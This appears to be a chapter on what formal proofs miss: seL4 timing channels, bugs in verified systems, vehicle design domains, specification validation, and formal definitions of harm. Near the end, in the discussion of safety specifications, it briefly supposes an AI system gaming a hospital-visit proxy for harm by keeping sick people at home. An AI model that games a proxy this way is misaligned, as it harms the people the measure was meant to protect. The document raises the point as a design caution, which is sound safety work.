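*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that the team had warned that its information-flow proof would miss a leak through any part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of the proof's completion in November 2012, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the processor the team had used. When the kernel switched between partitions, it did not clear the "exclusive monitor", a small piece of processor state that two special instructions use, so one partition could conceivably signal to another through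 it. The theorem remained true of its model, which did not contain the monitor. The researchers then turned to a much more detailed model of the processor, written by others, to prove that they had missed no similar state.

Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy. They also point out that a proof may guarantee nothing if one of its assumptions fails. The information-flow theorem, for example, holds only with device interrupts turned off. A builder who needs interrupts, and cares only about keeping memory separate, might reasonably expect the memory part of the theorem to still hold. It may well do so, but nobody had proved it separately, and the theorem gives no assurance once interrupts are on.

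### Timing leaks and time protection

The confidentiality theorem compares what a partition can observe in two runs. In its model, a partition can't observe how long anything takes, so a secret that changes only a program's speed makes no difference to the comparison.

On a real processor it makes a difference because of caches, which store recently used data for faster access. Partition A can use a cache to send a bit to partition B. To send 1, A reads through a large amount of its own memory, which pushes B's data out of the cache. To send 0, it does nothing. B then times its own memory accesses, and slow accesses mean 1. Neither partition has accessed the other's memory. Sison explains that caches lie below the agreed interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast instructions run.

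Time protection, proposed by Qian Ge and colleagues, is a set of kernel mechanisms for closing these channels. The kernel must either divide each piece of this hidden state between the partitions or reset it at every switch. It can divide the large outer caches by assigning each partition memory addresses that map to a different region of the cache. It cannot divide the small caches inside each processor core this way, so it has to flush them.

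The flush takes longer if A has left more to clear, so the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before it starts B. In a made-up case, the switch usually takes between 40 and 90 microseconds, and the kernel always waits until 100 have passed. If a rare switch takes 110, B starts late and learns something about A. Preventing this leak therefore requires a reliable upper bound on the switching time. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that work to establish that bound for seL4 with high assurance was still in progress in July 2026.

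Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors she tested had no way to flush some of this state, so no kernel could close every channel on them. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a hardware platform based on the open RISC-V instruction set. Cheshire now has an instruction that flushes all the state inside a core and waits until a set time. The kernel can now also divide the outer cache into regions of different sizes and flush them separately. The group's proof treats these features as an explicit contract between hardware and software, which makes the hardware maker responsible for a condition that was previously no one's responsibility.

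The proof was still unfinished in the fall of 2026. According to the abstract of Sison's *Where are we with time protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit on 2 September 2026, a change of approach removed the main reason the new work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs. The group also has to show that the C code touches only the memory addresses it is supposed to, which is the subject of Liang's *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*. People who run seL4 on ordinary processors should still assume that timing leaks are possible.

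Other researchers are working on the hardware's side of such contracts. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design reveals no more through timing than a stated contract permits. One such contract lets timing depend only on which addresses a program accesses, which branches it takes, and the inputs to instructions whose running time varies with their inputs. If a processor is proven to meet this contract, a programmer can prevent secrets from leaking through timing by keeping them out of all three.

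### Where verified software has failed

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the CompCert faults that Regehr's random tests exposed. CompCert's unverified front end mishandled a conversion between integer types, and the compiler silently produced a wrong program. In response, the developers extended the proof to such conversions.

The faults in the hardware model involved a PowerPC instruction that has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert's model of the processor set no such limit, so the compiler could produce instructions with numbers that did not fit. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would reject these instructions. The assembler did reject them, but CompCert's theorem could not establish that it would.

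*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports sixteen bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems spread data over several servers and have to keep working when messages are lost or servers crash. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. None were in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

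Suppose a verified server assumes that each request arrives whole. A few lines of unverified code read requests from the network and pass them to the server. If the network delivers a long request in two pieces, that code may pass on the first piece as if it were complete. The proof about the server is still correct, but it doesn't cover what the server does with a partial request.

Sixteen bugs in three research systems can't show how often verified software fails, and the study did not compare those systems with unverified ones of the same size. But it does suggest looking for bugs at these boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at them, and it could detect thirteen of the sixteen bugs automatically.

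Developers can avoid what the proof leaves out, or they can prove more. The makers of TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear plants, strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (2026) mentions CompCertELF, which adds a verified assembler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) goes further for xv6, a small teaching kernel, with a theorem about everything the whole machine does from power-on. The specification covers the serial port's input and output, so a user who types "echo hello world" must get "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof therefore covers the boot code, but it still assumes that the hardware matches its model.

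### Operational design domains

Vehicles need many more assumptions than kernels because they meet weather, roads and people. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems. They write the role of an assumption as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

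Here m is a model, x is the data used to build it, w is the real system and e is its real surroundings. The assumption A is a condition on u, the combination of all four. A proof that the model has property Ĝ becomes a guarantee G about the real system only if A is true. Li and colleagues found that the papers often left assumptions about sensors and perception vague and rarely stated those about neural networks.

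Makers of automated vehicles gather many of these conditions into an operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines this as the conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to operate safely, such as weather, places and times of day. For the braking car, it might be "paved roads in one industrial park, above 3°C, visibility at least 100 meters". In contract terms, the domain is part of the whole vehicle's assumption. The standard ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883, both cited in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), offer common terms for describing these domains.

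A domain can also include rules unrelated to physics. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a hospital robot that is able to drive through a crowded corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. If it enters the corridor during those hours, every guarantee that depends on the domain is void, even if it drives well.

A design domain written for people may not match what a neural network has learned. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. Almost any design domain for a taxiing aircraft would include clear afternoons, yet the aircraft's own shadow made TaxiNet's steering erratic. Reviewers should ask for evidence that the network works throughout its design domain, especially at the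 edges and in rare combinations of conditions.

### Reasonable assumptions about other drivers

A design domain restricts where a vehicle goes but not what other drivers do there. The following-distance formula needs numbers for other drivers' behavior, such as how hard the car in front may brake. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on assumptions in safety-related models for automated driving, identifies for a set of common situations which kinds of motion a safety model has to put limits on, such as another driver's braking, acceleration and response time, but it doesn't set the values of those limits.

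*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows one way to obtain these assumptions. It follows the standard in four driving scenarios, derives limits on road users' motion from recorded traffic, and measures how often people exceed each limit. That rate is the most useful result. If 1 in 10,000 braking maneuvers in the data is harder than 8 m/s², a manufacturer who assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² knows roughly how often the assumption will be false, at least on roads like those in the data.

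Regulators can also set the assumed numbers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a driver model from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In that model, the automated car reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², the other vehicle brakes at up to 7 m/s², and the two keep at least 2 meters apart at a standstill. If the other vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, it stops in 25 meters. That is about 3.6 meters shorter than at the assumed maximum of 7 m/s², a difference larger than the 2-meter standstill gap.

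A "reasonable" assumption here is one that a careful manufacturer may rely on, even if it is not always true. Some drivers will exceed any limit low enough to let traffic flow. Whoever sets the limit decides which collisions count as the automated car's failure rather than somebody else's.

### What a monitor can do when an assumption fails

Assumptions can fail in service, so engineers add monitors to check them. In the *Assume-Guarantee Contract Example* from the documentation for R2U2, a run-time monitoring tool, the tool reports "true" if the assumption and guarantee both hold, "false" if the assumption holds but the guarantee does not, and "inactive" if the assumption fails. An "inactive" result means that the proof no longer offers any protection, but it is easy to overlook on a screen full of results.

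Some assumptions are hard to monitor. The braking car can measure visibility and air temperature, but it can measure how well its tires grip mainly by braking. If it starts to brake 26 meters from the wall and ice limits its deceleration to 1 m/s², it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s, and a monitor will detect the poor grip too late to prevent the crash. A more useful monitor would check for earlier signs, such as a temperature near freezing, and slow the car before it needs to brake for the wall.

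A monitor that acts in time can switch the vehicle to a contract with weaker assumptions, if engineers have prepared one. At 5 m/s, the example car covers 2.5 meters before the brakes take hold and 6.25 meters while braking. With 1 meter for sensor error and 1 meter for the gap it must leave in front of the wall, it needs 10.75 meters. A second contract could therefore limit the speed to 5 m/s and assume only that the sensor works out to 15 meters. The car would lose time in fog but keep its guarantee. Engineers would also have to verify the change from one contract to the other, since a car that enters a fog bank at 10 m/s needs time to slow down.

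*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, 2026) describes a way to weaken a specification after an unexpected failure. The method takes a record of what happened, then finds and removes the smallest set of assumptions that the record contradicts. It then adapts the guarantees, because a controller may no longer be able to meet all of them. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining guarantees are acceptable, since a specification that a controller can meet may no longer include a guarantee that protected people.

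AGREE's contracts require a guarantee only while the assumptions have held at every moment so far. If fog cut visibility below the limit for one second an hour ago, the contract has required nothing of the sensor since then, even though the sky is now clear. Engineers who expect the sensor to return to normal have to specify that too, for instance by requiring accurate readings within a second of the fog lifting.

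Often the only response left is to stop, and stopping also depends on assumptions. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines cars that brake automatically when they lose the connection to a remote driver. Braking keeps the car from driving on without control, but it relies on the driver behind to brake too. The paper warns that not every driver can be counted on to brake as hard as possible in an emergency, or to brake at all. A fallback therefore needs its own contract that lists its assumptions and who is responsible for each.

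## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Every contract and safety envelope depends on somebody turning an intention into a formula without changing its meaning. DO-178C's traceability links don't show whether a formula has the same meaning as the sentence it came from. To check this, engineers translate the sentence into logic, try the formula on examples, look for contradictions, and ask someone who knows the system about what the tools find.

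### Translating an autopilot requirement

In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues worked through 74 requirements written in English. Lockheed Martin had published the requirements, along with models of the systems, as a test for formal methods tools. The team used FRET, an open-source NASA tool for writing requirements in a restricted form of English. FRET translates each requirement into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and explains the result in words and diagrams.

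One requirement concerned roll hold, an autopilot mode that keeps the airplane at a chosen bank angle, called the reference. If the airplane is banked at more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot shall set the reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. The team needed several attempts:

| Version | Meaning | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When "over 30 degrees and roll hold engagement" becomes true, the reference is 30 degrees on the same side | It applies only at the step where the condition becomes true |
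| 2 | Whenever that condition is true, the reference is 30 degrees on the same side | The moment of engagement is hidden inside a variable's name |
| 3 | On entry to roll hold mode, if the bank is over 30 degrees, the reference is 30 degrees on the same side | It matches the team's reading, but the autopilot model violates it |
| 4 | On entry to roll hold mode, if the bank is over 30 degrees, the reference is the bank angle one step earlier | The autopilot model satisfies it |

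If φ is the bank angle, version 3 in logic is

H((hold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬hold)) → (|φ| > 30 → ref = 30 · sign(φ))).

As in the braking example, H means "at every step so far". Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step of a run. The part before the main arrow is therefore true at exactly the steps where roll hold has just come on.

Another research team had formalized the same sentence as a rule that the reference is 30 whenever the bank angle exceeds 30. Mavridou and colleagues think this misrepresents the requirement because it leaves out the moment of engagement. Both teams were specialists, and the sentence was not unusually difficult.

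### Trying the formula on examples

FRET includes a simulator in which a person sets each variable's value at each step and sees whether the formula holds. The team used it to find the fault in version 1. When they made the condition true for two steps in a row and the response true only at the first, the formula still held, though they had wanted it to require the response at both steps.

The English word "if" allows either reading. A FRET tutorial from NASA discusses the same ambiguity in another requirement, which could apply every time its conditions hold or only when they become true.

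An example is useful when two candidate formulas disagree on it. Suppose the airplane enters roll hold at 20 degrees, and ten seconds later a gust rolls it to 35. If the engagement variable stays true while the mode is on, version 2 requires the reference to jump to 30 degrees, while version 3 requires nothing because the airplane was at 20 degrees when the mode engaged. The simulator can show this difference, but somebody who knows autopilots has to say which behavior is right.

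Tools can also test a whole set of requirements against an example. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation* lists two such checks. One tests whether the requirements are compatible with a given scenario, which reveals requirements that are too strict. The other tests whether they imply a statement that people expect to be true, which reveals requirements that are too weak. For example, the statement "a passenger who presses a button eventually gets out at a floor" would fail the second check against the lift requirement R, because a lift whose door never opens satisfies R.

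### Looking for contradictions

Another of the Lockheed Martin problems was an autopilot that moves between states called TRANSITION, STANDBY and NOMINAL. Two of its requirements, slightly shortened, were:

- From TRANSITION, the autopilot shall go to STANDBY when the pilot is in control.
- From TRANSITION, the autopilot shall go to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good.

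Each requirement is reasonable, and often only one of them applies. But if the pilot is in control while the system is supported and the data is good, the autopilot has to be in both STANDBY and NOMINAL at once. No design can meet both requirements, so they fail the realizability test that Gacek and colleagues added to AGREE. Mavridou and colleagues discovered the conflict when the model met the STANDBY requirement and failed the NOMINAL one. According to NASA, FRET itself now checks requirements for consistency.

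The team resolved the conflict by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the NOMINAL requirement. They could not have chosen this repair by logic alone, because adding "unless the system is supported and the data is good" to the STANDBY requirement would also have removed the contradiction. With that change, however, the autopilot would go to NOMINAL while the pilot was in control.

The team also checked for requirements that hold only because their conditions never arise, as happens when a contract's assumptions are impossible to meet. In the roll hold autopilot's model, they found a mode that the system could never enter, so any requirement that applied only in that mode would have passed.

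### Judging a counterexample

When a proof fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, and someone has to decide whether the requirement or the design is wrong. In the counterexample for version 3 of the roll hold requirement, the airplane started level. After 0.025 seconds it was banked at −90 degrees and roll hold had just come on, but the reference was 0 instead of −30 degrees.

No airplane rolls that fast, but the run led the team to discover that the model sets the reference from the bank angle one step before the mode engages. Version 4 describes this behavior, and the model checker proved it. But version 4 no longer limits the reference to 30 degrees, so an airplane that had been steadily banked at 60 degrees would have to stay at 60, which the English sentence forbids. The team suspected that the model was incomplete or wrong, and their results still list the requirement as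 violated.

An engineer can easily keep changing a formula until the proof succeeds and end up with a description of whatever the design does. A reviewer should compare the final formula with the sentence it was meant to formalize and ask why they differ at each point.

Mavridou and colleagues divided the work among a requirements expert, a verification expert and a control engineer who served as the domain expert. They captured 69 of the 74 requirements. Of the other five, one needed a kind of timing condition that FRET did not yet support, one was trivial, one fell outside the model, and two were unclear even to the control engineer. The model checker Kind 2 analyzed 64 requirements. It proved 23, found 23 violated and could not decide 18.

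Some of the 23 violations came from faulty requirements, and others could have come from simplifications the team made for the tool, so 23 is not the number of design errors. For example, the team replaced the cosine function with "some number between −1 and 1", and the tool returned a counterexample in which the cosine of 0 was 0.

### What 281 "shall" statements revealed

An earlier project applied these checks to a complete set of requirements. *Proving the Shalls*, a 2006 article by Miller, Tribble and colleagues at Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, describes their study of the part of a flight guidance system that decides which guidance modes are active. The system was not a real product, but the team designed it to be typical in size and complexity.

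They began with English "shall" statements and then built a separate model of the system's behavior, with 41 inputs and 16 small state machines. They also translated all 281 statements into temporal logic by hand. Two patterns were enough:

- AG p: in every state the system can reach, p is true.
- AG(p → AX q): whenever p is true, q is true in every possible next state.

For example, one statement required the flight director, which displays steering cues to the pilot, to come on when the autopilot engages. This became

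AG((¬FD ∧ ¬AP) → AX(AP → FD)).

Most translations took a few minutes, and the model checker could verify all 281 properties in less than an hour. Building the model took several weeks.

While building the model, the team found that some of the statements were wrong and that many more needed reorganizing. Model checking then revealed errors that simulation had missed. For example, one statement required Heading Select mode to come on whenever the pilot pressed the heading switch, but the backup side of the system ignored the switch, and another event at the same moment could take precedence over it. The team added both conditions to make the statement more accurate.

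The more dangerous errors also involved simultaneous events, such as a pilot pressing a switch just as the system locked on to a navigation signal. Some combinations left two modes active when only one should have been, or no mode active when one was required. On the active side, 21 inputs could change in the same step, giving about two million combinations. Engineers can't think through that many cases, so the team ranked the events by priority and used the model checker to confirm that the safety properties still held.

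Miller and colleagues also used a theorem prover to look for behavior that might confuse pilots. They tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always has a visible effect. The proof failed because the system ignores the switch if the cues are already on and the airplane is flying too fast. The team recorded this as an exception and proved the property for all other cases. Someone who knew little about aircraft could have suggested the property, but it takes a pilot or an avionics engineer to judge whether the exception is acceptable.

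The article reports "numerous errors" in the requirements and the model but gives no total, so an error rate can't be calculated from it. It does show that comparing two descriptions of the same system is a good way to find mistakes in both. But the same team wrote the statements and the model, so if they had misunderstood what pilots need, the mistake could have entered both without causing any of the 281 proofs to fail.

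### How well people read temporal logic

All of this assumes that a person can tell from a formula what it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested that assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *STL* (2023). They had found 25 papers claiming that temporal-logic specifications are easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Their experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each of 62 adults saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements, and the participant chose one of three answers:

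- Valid: every plan that meets the specification wins the game for blue.
- Invalid: no plan can meet it.
- Invalid: some plans that meet it let blue lose.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

More often than not, participants were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of checking whether every permitted plan would win. Missing a flawed specification is an especially serious error in a safety review, whose purpose is to find the bad behavior that a specification allows.

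Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve the scores, although participants preferred the English version. Presenting the specification as a decision tree did not help either. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for correct answers, too small a difference for a reviewer to use.

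The experiment has limits. The task was a game that nobody had practiced, the opponents never moved, and a mistake cost a participant less than a dollar. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The specifications were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so real ones could be harder to read. Siu and colleagues do not claim their figures would hold for professionals checking a real robot. They recommend letting people compare several specifications instead of judging one alone, and showing example behaviors beside the formula.

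People with training make mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a research talk introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds of questions, three with students in a logic course (90, 57 and 11 of them) and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into LTL, the step on which every specification depends.

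Two common mistakes involve the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Suppose someone wants every call to a lift to get a response. The correct formula is

G(call → F arrive).

Without the G, the formula covers only a call made at the first moment, and the lift may ignore all later ones. LTL's operator U also requires more than the English word "until". The sentence "the door stays locked until the guard enters a code" is true in everyday English even if the guard never comes, but "locked U code" also requires that the guard eventually enter a code, which no door can ensure.

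Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers about sequences of states. Participants did better than in the capture-the-flag experiment, as expected, since they were trained and chose between two answers instead of three. But they showed signs of the same bias. In one round, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except when the sequence violated the formula.

### Specifications written by language models

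A language model might do this translation for people who find it hard. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements taken from real software documents. Each model attempted each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been superseded. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that general-purpose models are becoming useful for drafting formulas, even without special training. They cite an accuracy of 46.4% for NL2CTL, an earlier system specially trained to translate requirements into a related logic, and only 2% for a model that relied on a few examples in its prompt.

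Newcomb and Ochoa judged every formula by hand. They had written their own formula for each requirement, but they used it only as a guide and accepted any formula that fit the sentence. They also measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, this is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three correct formulas out of five, pass@1 is 60% and pass@3 is 100%. The second figure is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct formula, and the capture-the-flag results suggest that many people can't. Agreement between attempts is not a reliable guide either, since a model may repeat the same misreading every time.

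Other studies judge correctness differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes another group's evaluation that counts a formula as correct only if it matches the meaning an expert intended. A reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence therefore counts as an error if the expert intended the other one. One of the sentences used to test *LTLGuard*'s own method was so garbled that the researchers could not work out its meaning even with the reference formula.

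Specifying a whole system is a larger task than translating one sentence, and models often fail at it. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing distributed and concurrent systems. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was told the names that the test expected. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) also checks both syntax and meaning in its evaluation of 30 models, and it introduces a dataset of 205 specifications.

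Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same outputs under different rules, which earlier benchmarks had left unstated. Changing the rules alone cut the share of specifications graded correct from 10.0% to 1.7%. Anyone who quotes an error rate for this task therefore needs to state the grading rule too.

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studies translations of textbook statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It found errors in 0.5% of the GPT-6 Astra translations that Lean accepted as well formed, and in 1.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. These are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the translations that an automatic judge had passed. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

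In the clearest error, Opus 5.5's formal statement was supposed to count the different groups (a type of algebraic structure) with n elements. Lean filled in an unintended default multiplication, and the resulting statement claimed that a certain product always equals 1, which is false when n is 4. A customer's requirement often lacks the settled meaning that a textbook theorem has, so there may be nothing definite to compare its translation with.

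### Lahiri's argument about intent

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that turning what people want into checkable specifications is now the main obstacle to reliable software. AI systems write code faster than people can review it, and their mistakes look plausible. Tools for checking code against a specification have matured over decades, but they can't be used without one. A language model can draft the specification, but someone still has to check that the draft matches what the user wanted, and only the user knows that.

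His first example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4], because 2 appeared twice. Both results fit the request, and a proof that the code meets either specification would not show which one the user meant.

Lahiri proposes testing a specification before anyone writes the code. The user supplies some inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is "sound" on these tests if it accepts every correct output, and its "completeness" is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects. (Soundness has a different meaning in DO-333, where it describes an analysis method.)

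He applies this to a specification that GPT-4 had written for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labeled it "strong". Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so that the correct result is [2, 3]:

| Altered output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
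| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

On these four outputs, the specification's completeness is 50%. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should instead require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Like the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, the reviewers saw that the specification allowed good results but missed that it also allowed bad ones.

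TiCoder, a system from the same line of research, needs the user to check only a few examples. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

Lahiri argues persuasively that specifications are a bottleneck, and the geofence and MCAS failures fit his account. Most of the evidence for his remedy comes from small, self-contained programming problems, as he concedes, and much of it comes from his own group. Proof can also be a bottleneck. In the Lockheed Martin study, the model checker could not decide 18 of the 64 requirements it analyzed, including all four for a small neural network.

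### Which checks need an agreed example

Some checks compare a specification only with itself or with a model, so they can run before people agree on what the system should do in any particular case. Other checks need at least one behavior that people agree is right or wrong.

| Check | Needs an agreed example of right behavior? | A fault it found or could find |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No | A formula that no tool can read |
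| Contradictions and realizability | No | An autopilot that must be in two states at once |
| Conditions that never arise | No | A requirement about a mode the system cannot enter |
| Comparison with a separate model | Not to find a mismatch, but usually to decide which side is wrong | A heading switch that the backup side ignores |
| Simulation and scenarios | Yes | An "if" that applies only when its condition becomes true |
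| Correct and altered outputs | Yes | A specification that accepts an empty list |
| Comparison with an expert's formula | Yes, and the expert's formula supplies it | A dropped "always" |

A specification can pass every check that needs no example and still mean the opposite of what people wanted. Suppose a confused engineer swaps the two states in the corrected autopilot requirements. The autopilot then goes to NOMINAL when the pilot is in control, and to STANDBY when the pilot is not in control, the system is supported, and the sensor data is good. These requirements do not contradict each other, a design can meet them, and their conditions arise. If the same engineer had built the model with the same mistake, the proof would succeed too. To catch the mistake, someone has to look at a case in which the pilot is in control and know what the autopilot should do.

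## Defining harm to humans in a formula

A pilot can usually say what an autopilot should do in a given case. It is harder to say what counts as harm to humans. Almost everyone thinks it harmful to push a stranger down the stairs, but people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Bradley, who called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Anyone who wants to prove that an AI system harms nobody still has to define harm in a formula or find a substitute for it.

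### What a safety specification has to do

Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety specification written in the terms of the world model, so it can refer only to things that the model describes. One of their examples is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Making this precise requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They accept that neither is easy to define, and they allow the definitions to use unobservable quantities, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome if asked.

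The specification should also encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. It must also be possible to satisfy completely. A system can fully satisfy "cause at most one injury per million hours", but not "make people as healthy as possible", because it could always do more.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked:

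| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that connect human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formulas that AI systems compose from parts, all of which humans have audited |
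| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context |

The geofence and the 1.5-meter taxiing bound are at level 3. A general definition of harm would be at level 6.

A specification can be learned from data about people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most such data, however plentiful, fits several sets of preferences equally well. For example, a man who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or fear lifts, and whether locking the stairwell would harm him depends on which is true. The learned preferences are also usually hard for a person to inspect.

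People can also write a conservative condition, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, such as a rule that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. They can specify the whole system but not its parts, as Boeing did with TaxiNet, or write the formula by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them, and finding cases where two candidates differ.

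They also sketch specifications for particular applications. A machine that makes DNA to order should reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, and experts can at least begin to list those sequences. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which only restates the problem. A measurable proxy, such as the number of hospital visits, might track harm well until a capable system optimized for it, since the system could lower the number by keeping sick people at home.

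### Lists of forbidden conditions

In 1994, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed giving a planner, a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, a list of conditions it must not bring about. In a simple version, any listed condition that is false before any action in the plan must still be false afterwards.

Suppose the list for a household robot contains "a person is burned" and "a person is cut". The robot is then forbidden to pour hot tea over a guest. This is easy to check, and anyone can read the list and see what it covers. But the robot is still allowed to leave a toolbox on the stairs, because nobody falls until an hour later. Adding "an object is on the stairs" to the list fixes only this case. If the rule instead covered everything that happens after an action, the robot would break it by handing somebody a kitchen knife if he cut himself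 with it the following week. The rule has to specify which later events count as caused by the robot.

The list also forbids a surgical robot from making an incision, and it allows the household robot to do nothing while a person burns himself on a stove the robot never touched. The Air Force's "do no harm" requirements for Auto GCAS were largely a list too, which was workable because engineers knew most of the situations an F-16 gets into.

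### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the account of harm that they consider the most widely accepted: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Let a be the action, y its outcome, and U a number for how well off the person is. Let ā be a default action and Y_ā the outcome that it would have produced. In slightly simplified form, the harm is

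h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}.

The formula averages over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. It counts as harm only the cases in which the person would have been better off, and as benefit those in which the person would have been worse off.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The default is no treatment, and U is 1 for survival and 0 for death. For 100 typical patients, the figures are:

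| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 50 who would die untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Deaths among the 50 who would survive untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All deaths | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected benefit per patient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both treatments raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%, so their benefit minus their harm is the same. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

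An ordinary clinical trial could not distinguish the treatments, because 80% of patients survive under each. From the survival rates alone, we can conclude only that the expected harm of either treatment is between 0 and 0.2. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the treatment works. A proof that a system keeps this kind of harm below a limit therefore depends heavily on the world model. Like noninterference, this definition of harm compares what happened with a run that did not happen.

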